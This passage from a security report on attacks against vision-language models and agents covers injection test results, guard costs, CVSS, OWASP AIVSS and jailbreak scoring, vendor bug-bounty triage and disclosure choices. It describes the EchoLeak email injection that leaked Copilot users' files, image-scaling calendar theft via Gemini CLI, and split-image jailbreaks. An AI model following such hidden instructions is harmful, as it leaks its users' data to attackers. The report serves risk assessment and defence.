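The attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 is also uncertain. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the test covered 129 scenarios, so the true rate could still be about 2.3%. The safeguards almost certainly helped, since the chance of all 129 attacks failing would be under 1% if the rate were still 3.7%. But these are Anthropic's scenarios, and a new type of attack could succeed more often.

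Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports an improvement for the cheaper Haiku 5.5 as well. These results don't cover Anthropic's latest models, which it announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

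Resistance to injection is also weak evidence that a model will perceive altered images correctly. Opus 5 is among the hardest models to command through a web page, yet in the transfer study described earlier, altered images made it describe the attacker's chosen picture in 75.6% of trials.

### What vendors and operators can each change

The filters that a commercial vendor adds for all its customers can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic's old safeguards barely helped, but the improved ones cut successful attacks by about 82%. The vendor also sees attacks on many customers at once and can pay outsiders to find more. Anthropic, for example, reports on a live bug bounty alongside its tests of coding, computer use and browser use.

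But a vendor's safeguards may not apply everywhere its model runs. The zero for Opus 5 was measured with a mode that scans what the model reads and reviews risky actions before they run. A company that builds its own agent on the API can't assume it gets the same protection. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt.

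The operator of an open model has to choose, install and test every layer of defense. The AdaptiveVPI results suggest that simply adding a public detector is a poor strategy, since most of the detectors tested made almost no difference. But the operator can do things that a customer of a closed model can't, such as replacing the encoder with an adversarially trained one or controlling every step of the preprocessing.

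Containment is largely up to whoever builds the product in both cases, even if a vendor supplies the sandbox.

### How to state the residual risk

Suppose a company runs a computer-use agent for 10 million sessions a year. As in the earlier worked estimate, 10,000 of these involve a planted image and 100 end in a completed attack. The company is considering a guard that checks every action and performs like DeAction on the computer-use agent in the benchmark. If each check takes one second and costs $0.001, and a session has 20 actions, the guard would add 20 seconds to each session and cost $200,000 a year.

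| | Attacker unaware of the guard | Attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attacks without the guard | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks prevented | 34 | 8 |
| Residual attacks | 66 | 92 |
| False alarms per attack prevented | about 25,000 | about 100,000 |
| Cost per attack prevented | about $5,900 | about $25,000 |

The estimate of about 830,000 false alarms a year is based on 5 in 60 harmless sessions triggering one. That rate comes from a small test and could easily be off by a factor of two. Even so, the guard would not be worth its cost if an average attack cost the victim $500. A single mitigation factor, like the one in AIVSS, would hide both the difference between the columns and the cost of the guard.

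The company could instead check only the actions that send data, spend money or delete something. If those are one action in 20, the delay falls to a second per session and the cost to $10,000 a year. The guard should still prevent most of the attacks it would have caught before, provided the actions it skips are harmless.

A second guard reduces risk only if it stops attacks that the first one misses. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same attacks. An adaptive attacker will look for attacks that get past both, so an assessor has to test the guards together, against an attacker who knows about all of them.

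## How is severity scored, and do the scores hold up?

Security teams use severity scores to decide which flaws to fix first. The two most relevant to image attacks are the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0 to 10 scale for software flaws, and OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to what an AI agent can do. Both can single out a dangerous agent, but neither works well for attacks that succeed only some of the time or that do harm by deceiving people.

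### How CVSS v4.0 works

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS and released version 4.0 in 2023. An assessor picks a value for each of eleven base metrics, and a calculator turns the combination into a score. FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, divides the metrics into two sets. Exploitability metrics describe how easily an attacker can use the flaw and by what technical means. Impact metrics describe the direct consequences for the vulnerable system and for "subsequent systems", which are other systems affected as a result.

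The table applies the metrics to the calendar theft described earlier, in which hidden text in an image caused Gemini CLI to email a user's calendar data to the attacker. The allowed values come from Rapid7 (2023) and Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*. The last column is an illustrative judgement, not an official rating.

| Metric | Allowed values | Calendar theft |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Network: the picture comes from the internet |
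| Attack Complexity | Low, High | Low: no active safeguard stands in the way |
| Attack Requirements | None, Present | Present: the user must have connected Zapier with automatic approval |
| Privileges Required | None, Low, High | None: the attacker needs no account |
| User Interaction | None, Passive, Active | Passive or Active: the user uploads the picture |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system | None, Low or High for each | None, Low, None: Gemini CLI carries out a task that its user never gave it |
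| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of subsequent systems | None, Low or High for each | High, Low, None: calendar data leaks and an unwanted email goes out |

Some of these choices are debatable. According to Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming*, an active interaction is one that the targeted user performs intentionally, such as disabling a security feature. A user uploads a picture intentionally but doesn't know that it carries instructions.

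FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) stresses that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The score describes the worst case for any system that has the flaw, so FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* recommends adding threat metrics, which reflect how attackers are using the flaw, and environmental metrics, which adapt the score to a particular deployment. A score labelled CVSS-B uses only the base metrics, while a CVSS-BTE score uses all three groups.

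### Where image attacks fit badly

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack works. In the visual-invariance study, the same images worked much more often on some models than on others, but an assessor can only rate attack complexity as Low or High and attack requirements as None or Present. Sysdig notes that an attack that needs brute force or many attempts may fall under attack requirements. An attack that works once in a hundred tries would then be rated Present, but an assessor might give the same rating to one that works every second time.

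CVSS suits false beliefs even worse, because it measures damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. When a model wrongly reports to a doctor that a scan shows no lesion, the software keeps running and no data leaks. The assessor could call the wrong answer a loss of integrity, but would then have to rate it Low or High without a metric for harm to the patient. Tarlogic points out that version 4.0 has metrics for human safety, but these aren't among the eleven base metrics.

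Some evidence suggests that security practitioners underrate this kind of harm. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that, in OWASP's 2026 ranking of risks for language-model applications, voters put misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. The incident data moved it up two places. Most of that misinformation is presumably unrelated to attacks, but it shows that wrong answers can do damage even when nobody breaks into a system.

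The last problem is that CVSS assumes an identifiable vulnerable system, typically an application, an operating system or a driver. With image attacks, that could be the vision encoder, the whole model or the product, and the choice changes the score. For example, the calendar leak counts as damage to a subsequent system if the vulnerable system is Gemini CLI alone, but as damage to the vulnerable system itself if that system includes the accounts connected to Gemini CLI.

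A developer may also be unable to fix a misperception attack without retraining the encoder, and the same picture may work on models from several companies. An image-scaling attack instead depends on specific code that shrinks the picture, which the product's developer can change. CVSS therefore suits image-scaling attacks much better than it suits a perturbation that makes a panda look like a dog.

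### A test of traditional scores on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether existing scoring systems can distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types: white-box jailbreaks, black-box jailbreaks, prompt injection, evasion, finding out what data a model was trained on, copying a model, and poisoning.

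The researchers rated every attack with CVSS, DREAD, OWASP's Risk Rating and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). DREAD and OWASP's system use numerical ratings, while SSVC is a decision tree. Three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI, rated each factor independently. The researchers then averaged the three ratings, rounded the result and reviewed the reasoning behind it.

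They then measured how much each factor varied across the attacks. For numerical factors they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For factors with named values they used entropy:

$$\text{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of attacks that received value $i$. If every attack gets "Network" for its attack vector, the entropy is zero and the factor doesn't distinguish them. If half get Low complexity and half get High, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two values.

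The scores varied little between attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that many of the scoring factors, especially those with rigid sets of values, such as CVSS's, are inadequate for attacks on language models. Scoring systems with more general factors distinguished better between the attacks. The researchers recommend developing more flexible metrics designed for language models.

The low variation is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it. The study has no independent measure of how harmful each attack is, so some of the attacks may be about equally severe. Averaging three raters' scores also pulls the results towards the middle. The researchers rated attacks in general rather than in particular products, although the product often determines the harm.

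The raters are another weak point. To check them, the researchers compared their ratings with official ones for nine known software flaws. The CVSS values (from versions 2 and 3) matched completely for seven of the nine flaws, but the SSVC values did for only one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to the passage of time, since attackers may have stopped exploiting an old flaw. But three of the nine SSVC disagreements concern whether the technical impact is partial or total, which wouldn't change with age. The CVSS matches may also overstate the raters' accuracy, because the official ratings were public and the AI systems could have seen them in training.

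### How AIVSS adjusts a score for agents

AIVSS is an attempt at an AI-specific severity score. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and there seems to be no later version. Its premise is that an agent's capabilities amplify an ordinary flaw. In OWASP's example, a database flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but much worse in an agent that can read the database and email its contents to a competitor.

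The assessor starts with a CVSS v4.0 base score and rates the agent on ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in sandboxes or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions and answers | Natural language drives plans and tools |
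| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation and strict guardrails | High variation and weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Full record of its decisions | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
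| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching between roles | Takes on new roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or write and run code |

The sum $S$ of the ten ratings determines the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), which is the number of points that the agent's capabilities add:

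$$\text{AARS} = (10 - \text{CVSS}) \times \frac{S}{10} \times \text{ThM}$$

The term $10 - \text{CVSS}$ is the room left between the base score and the maximum. The threat multiplier ThM is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed description exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97. The final score also takes account of defences:

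$$\text{AIVSS} = (\text{CVSS} + \text{AARS}) \times M$$

The mitigation factor $M$ is 1.00 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. A strong defence must be effective, tested and consistently enforced under real conditions. $M$ defaults to 1.00 unless the assessor shows that a defence works. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and above 8.9 are Critical.

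OWASP's closest example to an image injection is a text attack that gradually changes the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the ten ratings add up to 6.5, so

$$\text{AARS} = 7.9 \times 0.65 \times 0.97 \approx 5.0$$

and the final score is 7.1, or High. OWASP advises that when the uplift is much larger than the base score, as it is here, the agent's owner should restrict its autonomy, memory or tools instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. That is sensible advice for image attacks, where a complete fix may not exist.

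However, the base score in this example looks too low. OWASP rates user interaction as Active because the attacker has to converse with the assistant, but that metric covers what the targeted user does, not what the attacker does. Correcting the rating would raise the base score.

### One image-scaling flaw in four products

Suppose the same image-scaling flaw affects four products. The first is a chat interface that answers questions about pictures and has a filter that catches some injections. The second is an agent that can use email and other tools without asking the user. The third is the same agent, except that the user must confirm every action. The fourth is a captioner, an open model that a company runs on its own server, with no defences, to describe pictures.

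All the inputs below are illustrative. Every product has a CVSS base score of 5.0 to keep the comparison simple, though real base scores would differ because the agent can do more damage than the captioner. The threat multiplier is 0.97 because the scaling attack has been demonstrated.

| | Chat interface | Agent, automatic approval | Agent, enforced confirmation | Self-hosted captioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
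| Autonomy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Language | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Context | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Identity | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | 2 | 7 | 6 | 1.5 |
| AARS | 0.97 | 3.40 | 2.91 | 0.73 |
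| Mitigation factor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| **AIVSS** | 5.0 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Band | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |

For the agent with automatic approval, the calculation is $(5.0 + 5.0 \times 0.7 \times 0.97) \times 1.00 = 8.395$, which rounds to 8.4.

AIVSS correctly ranks this agent as the most urgent problem, but the rest of the ranking is less convincing. The captioner scores higher than the agent with confirmation, even though the captioner can only write a wrong description and that agent can send email if its user clicks the wrong button.

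OWASP could reasonably reply that it designed AIVSS for agents, which the captioner isn't, and that it tells assessors to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so the difference between 5.7 and 5.3 shouldn't matter. More realistic base scores would also help. If the captioner's base score were 2.0 and the agent's 8.0, the captioner would get 3.2 and the agent with confirmation 6.1. But the formula should also work with equal base scores, and here it fails because it lowers the score too much for mitigation.

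### Does the formula make sense?

Confirmation lowers the agent's score twice, by reducing the autonomy rating from 1 to 0 and by counting as a strong mitigation. The change in autonomy alone would lower the score from 8.4 to 7.9 (High), and the mitigation factor alone would lower it to 5.6 (Medium). Together they give 5.3, only 0.3 points lower than the mitigation factor alone. The choice of where to count confirmation matters much more, because it can change the severity rating. A confirmation click could also count a third time, as active user interaction in the CVSS base score.

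This credit assumes that confirmation works. A misleading confirmation box, like those Wiz found in coding assistants, isn't a strong mitigation. The agent would score 6.6 with a factor of 0.83 and 7.9 with a factor of 1.00.

The mitigation factor also limits how high a score can go. The part of the formula in brackets can't exceed 10, so a product with strong mitigation can't score more than

$$10 \times 0.67 = 6.7$$

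which is Medium. For example, OWASP gives 9.9 to an agent that an attacker can use to infect a company's internal systems. If the company showed that it had strong defences, the score would fall to 6.6, however much damage the rare successful attack might do. Partial mitigation caps the score at 8.3, so it rules out a Critical rating.

This conflicts with OWASP's description of the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor". With strong mitigation, every flaw with a base score above 6.7 gets a final score below its base. The same happens at a base of 5.0 if the ten ratings add up to 5 or less. The chat interface in the example also scores just below its base of 5.0 before rounding.

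A simple repair would be to apply the mitigation factor only to the uplift:

$$\text{AIVSS}' = \text{CVSS} + \text{AARS} \times M$$

The scores would then be 8.4 for the agent with automatic approval, 6.9 for the one with confirmation, 5.8 for the chat interface and 5.7 for the captioner. This order is more plausible, and no score could fall below its base. But a defence that almost eliminated the original flaw would get no credit.

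The threat multiplier, by contrast, makes too little difference. If criminals began using image-scaling attacks, the agent's score would rise only from 8.4 to 8.5. OWASP sets the two multiplier values close together because attackers can often copy a prompt injection as plain language and can use AI to turn a demonstration into a working attack. This reasoning holds well for text drawn into a picture but is weaker for pixel noise, which may fail to transfer to another model. Because the values are so close, AIVSS scores barely reflect how often attacks happen.

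The formula also omits the attack success rate. OWASP recognises that a flaw in an agent may be triggered only some of the time, and that assessors should therefore think in probabilities. But the only related factor is non-determinism, which raises the score when an agent's behaviour varies. All else being equal, an attack that works every time on a predictable agent scores lower than one that works occasionally on an erratic agent.

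Scoring false beliefs also remains a problem. In the earlier example, a prepared image makes a hospital's model overlook a tumour. If the assessor uses OWASP's base score of 2.1 for inaccurate results and rates the model like the captioner, the final score is 3.2, which is Low. An assessor could justify a higher base score, but would have to consider medical consequences that the formula doesn't include.

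AIVSS may also separate flaws less well than CVSS does. OWASP's ten worked examples range from 2.1 to 9.4 under CVSS (three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low), but only from 7.1 to 10.0 under AIVSS (seven Critical and three High). Only one pair of examples changes places between the two rankings, although OWASP says the amplification can significantly reshuffle the CVSS ranking.

The formula compresses the scores. For an agent with a sum of 7, raising the base score from 2.0 to 8.0 raises the AIVSS score only from 7.4 to 9.4. The examples may exaggerate the effect because OWASP chose them to illustrate severe risks and assumed no mitigation in any of them.

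OWASP acknowledges that the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws but don't measure the distance between them. A step from 5.0 to 6.0 needn't mean the same increase in harm as one from 9.0 to 10.0, so averaging scores makes no sense. OWASP also calls the 0.67 provisional. The project's contributors agreed on it as a starting point and intend to adjust it once organisations report how well their mitigations work.

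Relying on bands doesn't fully solve the first problem. With partial mitigation, the agent with automatic approval scores 7.0, which is High, but it would drop to 6.8, which is Medium, if another assessor rated one factor half a point lower. The formula also adds and multiplies ordinal ratings, which treats the steps between them as equal. Assessors should therefore publish the ten ratings and the mitigation factor with the score, and recalculate it with values a reasonable colleague might have chosen.

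### Scores for jailbreaks

Neither CVSS nor AIVSS is well suited to jailbreaks, because the victims may have no connection to the system. One of two more specialised scores is the Jailbreak Rating Framework, published in draft in November 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework rates a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria: how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to deploy, and how easy it is to discover.

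Capability gain matters most and limits the effect of the other ratings. A jailbreak scores zero on capability gain if attackers could already do the same with existing tools. This test is useful for image jailbreaks, since an attacker may be able to get the same help from an open model. But the framework covers only cyberattacks, so it wouldn't help score a jailbreak that gets a model to undress a woman in a photograph. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

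0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI models, uses a formula instead. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines the share of vendors affected ($B_V$), the share of models affected ($B_M$), the share of test subjects for which the jailbreak works ($R$) and the quality of the answers ($F$):

$$\text{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25\,B_V + 0.15\,B_M + 0.30\,R + 0.30\,F)$$

In its example, the score is 6.95 for a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects and produces answers of 80% quality. Unlike CVSS, this formula explicitly counts transfer between companies. CS-DJ, which worked on all six commercial models in the PHANTOM study, would get the full 4 points for vendors and models if those six were the test set. However, the formula has no term for how much harm the answers could do.

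### Decision trees

SSVC replaces the number with a recommended action. The assessor answers a few questions, and each combination of answers leads to a decision, such as fixing the flaw at once or waiting for the next planned release. The version that Mansour Bahar and Wazan used asks four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or is there at least a public demonstration?
- How useful is the flaw to an attacker?
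- Would an attacker gain partial or total control?
- Is the likely effect on public safety minimal or significant?

The first two questions have three possible answers each and the others have two each, so there are only 36 combinations. People can discuss them all in advance and agree what to do in each case, without having to decide how many points a danger to patients is worth compared with a leaked calendar.

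A deployer could write a simpler decision tree for image attacks by checking, in order, whether a stranger can get an image to the model, whether the model's output can cause serious harm, and whether a person who could spot the problem reviews the output before it takes effect. The agent with automatic approval would need an immediate fix. The one that requires confirmation could wait for the next release, but only if its confirmation boxes describe actions correctly. A captioner for holiday photos could also wait, but one that reads medicine labels to blind people could not, even though the two might get the same AIVSS score.

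Decision trees work best when an organisation has few possible responses and little data, which is the usual situation with image attacks. They are less useful for ranking many flaws that all lead to "fix now". Answering a tree's questions also takes judgement, and the poor match on SSVC in the nine-flaw check suggests that raters may disagree about the answers more than about CVSS values. Some disagreement is reasonable, because a model developer and a hospital have different responsibilities. OWASP is developing an SSVC approach for agents and intends people to use it with AIVSS, so that the tree turns a severity band into a decision.

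### Expected loss

An expected-loss estimate puts the risk in money. For each type of attack $i$, the assessor multiplies the expected number of completed attacks in a year, $n_i$, by the average loss from one, $L_i$:

$$\text{Expected annual loss} = \sum_i n_i L_i$$

In the browser-agent example from earlier sections, 100 completed attacks a year at $500 each would cost $50,000. Unlike scores, losses can be added up and compared with the price of a defence. The guard that checked only risky actions cost $10,000 a year. If it prevented 34 attacks, it would save $17,000, which is more than its price. Against an attacker who adapted to it, it would prevent only 8 attacks and save $4,000, which is less than its price. An AIVSS score can't show this because it doesn't include the number of attacks or the cost of the guard.

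The number of attacks is hard to estimate. The plausible range in the worked estimate ran from 0.8 to 10,000 a year, which means a loss of anywhere from $400 to $5 million. But the company may only need to judge whether it would face enough attacks without the guard for the guard to pay for itself, which is easier than estimating the exact number. That threshold is about 59 attacks a year if the guard removes 34% of them, and 250 if it removes 8%.

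An average loss can also hide a small chance of a very large one. If one image works either everywhere or nowhere, the same $50,000 average could mean a 90% chance of no loss and a 10% chance of losing $500,000. A large company might accept that risk, but a small one couldn't survive the loss. *CORTEX* tries to account for this with a risk-averse function, which gives severe outcomes extra weight, and by simulating many possible sets of inputs to show the spread of results. That spread is reliable only if the assessor enters realistic ranges for the inputs.

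Expected loss is the best of the three methods for deciding how much to spend on a particular product, if the assessor can put rough limits on the number of attacks and the damage from each. It is a poor guide when the main harm is a missed cancer or a humiliating fake photograph. Any price put on such harm is contentious, and the victim may not be the company's customer, in which case a company that counts only its own losses would put the risk close to zero. A decision tree that includes a question about harm to other people is safer in these cases. Neither method is practical for every one of hundreds of reported flaws, but a severity band is usually good enough to decide which ones deserve a closer look.

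## What do vendors do with a reported vulnerability?

A vendor's response to a reported image attack depends mainly on whether its staff consider the result a security vulnerability or model behaviour. A vulnerability gets a severity rating, usually a fix, often a reward and sometimes a CVE identifier (the public catalogue number for a software flaw). Undesirable model behaviour may get none of these, even if it could hurt someone.

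### How triage works

The vendor first tries to reproduce the problem. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, the reward scheme for its consumer assistant, asks for the conversation ID and a description of the attack, which must work on the latest version of the product. Image attacks on hosted models can be hard to reproduce because a provider can change a filter overnight, and the attack may no longer work when staff try it.

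The vendor then decides which team should handle the report. OpenAI has separate bounty programmes for security and safety, and its staff may move reports between them. The safety programme accepts issues that aren't security vulnerabilities but lead to material harm, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a vulnerability, which requires a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent to a useful feature and calls for protections against large-scale misuse.

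*Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, by Intigriti, a company that runs bounty programmes, gives a clear example of a vulnerability in which an injection makes a customer-service chatbot look up an order without authorisation and reveal another customer's details. CVSS can score this because it is a breach of confidentiality. Intigriti considers CVSS unsuitable for harmful or misleading answers.

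Triage may soon involve fewer people. Microsoft (2026) expects AI tools to find many more vulnerabilities and is adding automation to check the quality and severity of findings, though human developers are still involved. An automated check could easily confirm that an image made an agent send an email, but judging whether a false answer is dangerous would be harder to automate.

### What Microsoft counts as a vulnerability

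Microsoft publishes the most detailed severity rules of the vendors compared here. Its table has one entry for prompt injection and another for input perturbation, which covers adversarial examples, but rates them the same way:

| What the attack allows | Severity |
|---|---|
| Stealing another user's data or taking privileged actions on their behalf, with no user interaction | Critical |
| The same, with some interaction, such as a click | Important |
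| Only influencing or manipulating the model's output | None listed |

Severity therefore depends much more on an attack's result than on its method. A perturbed image that got an agent to send out private files would be as severe as a written command with the same effect, but one that only produced a false caption would have no listed severity, however reliably it worked.

The rules used to give more weight to false answers. In Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), severity was higher if the manipulated answer was shown to other users or used in decisions that affected them. The hospital example from earlier, in which a prepared scan makes a model overlook a tumour, could have qualified under that rule. In the current table it has no listed severity unless the attack also steals data or triggers a privileged action. (Microsoft reserves the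 right to classify issues that the document doesn't cover.)

Microsoft's 2023 explanation is still useful for separating attacks from ordinary mistakes. To qualify, text inserted into a prompt had to change the model's behaviour substantially, for example by making it do a completely different task. Microsoft explicitly included specially crafted images. A perturbation had to cause wrong outputs consistently and have a demonstrable security impact, so a collection of pictures that the model happened to misread didn't count.

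Microsoft handles harmful content separately, deciding whether an issue is in scope for investigation but giving it no severity rating. The categories include sexual content, self-harm and false information intended to deceive the public. An image jailbreak that produces such content might lead to an investigation, but the Copilot bounty normally doesn't pay for it.

Microsoft also pays less for attacks on the model than for some conventional flaws. The most severe and best-documented reports of "inference manipulation", the category for injection and perturbation, earn up to $8,000, compared with up to $12,000 for ordinary information disclosure and up to $30,000 for code injection. If a report qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays the highest, so a researcher who uses an image to steal data has a reason to present the finding as information disclosure.

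### How the other vendors compare

Google's reward programme for AI products, revised in October 2025, also focuses on the consequences of an attack. SecurityWeek reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data in flagship products, and up to $15,000 for reports of sensitive data theft. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples of indirect injections that qualify. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

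Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, written before that revision, gave two reasons for excluding jailbreaks. They typically affect only the user's own session, and it is hard to tell whether two of them exploit the same flaw, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. The second reason applies especially well to images, because one optimisation method can produce any number of different pictures. The first is weaker, because a jailbreak in the attacker's own session can still harm someone else, such as a woman whose photograph is altered to make her appear undressed.

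OpenAI's safety programme covers attacks in which text from a third party hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. According to OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. A vendor's summary, gend.co's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, reports that jailbreaks are out of scope, especially if they have no demonstrable safety or abuse impact.

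A threshold of 50% is sensible for triage, since staff can quickly check whether a reported attack works, but it is a poor measure of risk. An attack that works 20% of the time fails the test, yet an attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

The threshold is also hard to verify with a few trials. Six successes in ten attempts give a 95% Wilson interval of 31 to 83%. However, the reporter can choose the image, and an attack method with a low average success rate may still produce one image that works nearly every time and could qualify.

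Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks. In August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for "universal" ones, which work on a wide range of forbidden topics, in a programme that was initially invitation-only. Asking for universal jailbreaks avoids part of Google's problem with duplicates, because they are rarer than jailbreaks that work on a single request. An image that gets a model to answer only one forbidden question would not have qualified.

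Under rules like these, the image-scaling theft of calendar data is a borderline case. It leaks another person's data, but only if that person has approved Zapier's actions in advance, so Google did not accept it as a flaw in the default configuration. Similarly, Microsoft's Copilot bounty typically pays nothing for flaws that depend on user configuration. An assessor whose users have approved Zapier's actions in advance should still treat the attack as a risk.

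### EchoLeak and its scores

Microsoft accepted EchoLeak, a 2025 injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a vulnerability. The attacker sent the victim an email with hidden instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak information from the victim's work files, without the victim clicking anything. The attack used text, but an instruction in an image could have the same effect if the assistant read images from strangers and had the same access.

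Microsoft rated EchoLeak Critical, fixed it on its own servers and published it as CVE-2025-32711. This fits the current severity table, which rates theft of another user's data as Critical if it happens without the user clicking anything. The rating depended on the demonstrated leak, because the table would list no severity if the same email had only made Copilot give a silly summary.

Microsoft's CVSS score for EchoLeak was 9.3. A public database such as the US National Vulnerability Database can publish its own score next to the vendor's, and the two can differ without any disagreement about what the attacker did. Under CVSS version 3.1, a remote leak of highly confidential data that needs no account and no click scores

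- 7.5 if the damage stays within the vulnerable component
- 8.6 if the damage extends to another component
- 9.3 if the attacker can also make limited changes to data.

An analyst who treated the victim's files as part of Copilot and saw no change to any data would score the vulnerability 7.5, which is High rather than Critical. An assessor who finds two scores should compare the metrics behind them instead of averaging the scores.

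A high score also doesn't mean attackers are using a flaw. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a different Copilot flaw that also scored 9.3. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated its technical impact as total but recorded no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate it.

That record also shows that hosted AI products fit awkwardly into the CVE system. A record normally lists the affected versions of a product, so customers can check whether they need to update. This one has only a dash for the version because Microsoft runs the service, and customers mostly have to trust the vendor that the fix is in place.

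The vendor often issues the CVE identifier for its own product. If it decides that a report describes model behaviour rather than a vulnerability, there may be no public record of the report. This is one reason the absence of image attacks from vulnerability databases is weak evidence that products resist them.

### Two disclosure decisions

Researchers who find an attack have to decide whom to tell before they publish. Two image studies from 2026 reached opposite decisions.

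In *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks*, Rashid and Dasu (2026) studied jailbreaks that spread harmful content over several images, so that no single image looks harmful enough for the model to refuse. They notified OpenAI and Google, whose models they had tested, through official channels and offered the technical details, their results and a proposed defence. They also proposed to coordinate publication with the proceedings of a security conference, which would give the companies about 90 days, and were willing to adjust the schedule. When they revised the paper, they were still waiting for replies.

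They had good reason to notify the companies, because they had measured successful attacks on deployed models. They justify publishing by arguing that the flaw already exists and that secrecy would delay defences. That is a good argument for publishing eventually, but it doesn't settle when to publish or in how much detail.

The 90 days also protect less than they seem to. Rashid and Dasu are withholding their attack code, but their public preprint describes the algorithms in enough detail for qualified researchers to rebuild the attack. This mainly stops people who lack the skill or patience to do that. Because the attack is a jailbreak, which vendors' bounty programmes often exclude, even a quick reply might not lead to a severity rating or a deadline for a fix.

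Liu and Lao, who built VisInject, did not contact any frontier provider. They had uploaded one of their strongest images to ChatGPT. GPT-4o mentioned distortion in the picture, read the code in it correctly and did not output the attacker's web address. They concluded that they had no evidence of an attack that required private disclosure.

One failed attempt is very weak evidence. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of a single failure is $1-p$, which stays above 5% until $p$ exceeds 95%, so the test can't rule out an attack that usually works. Thirty independent failures would put the rate below about 10%, and about 300 would put it below 1%. Even then, the result would cover only GPT-4o and the images tested. Because the researchers didn't keep the transcript, nobody else can check what happened.

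Liu and Lao call the test a single suggestive result and accept that it can't show a general lack of transfer. But they also write that the attack is not effective against deployed frontier systems, which is a much stronger claim than one upload can support.

The decision not to notify OpenAI was still defensible, though the attack's weakness was a better reason for it than the failed test. The attack produced the chosen phrase in well under 1% of trials even on the open models used to build it, and earlier studies found that such images seldom transfer to other models. A notice would have given OpenAI's staff little to act on. However, sending one takes almost no effort, and a few dozen logged uploads to several companies' models would have given the researchers a much firmer basis for deciding.

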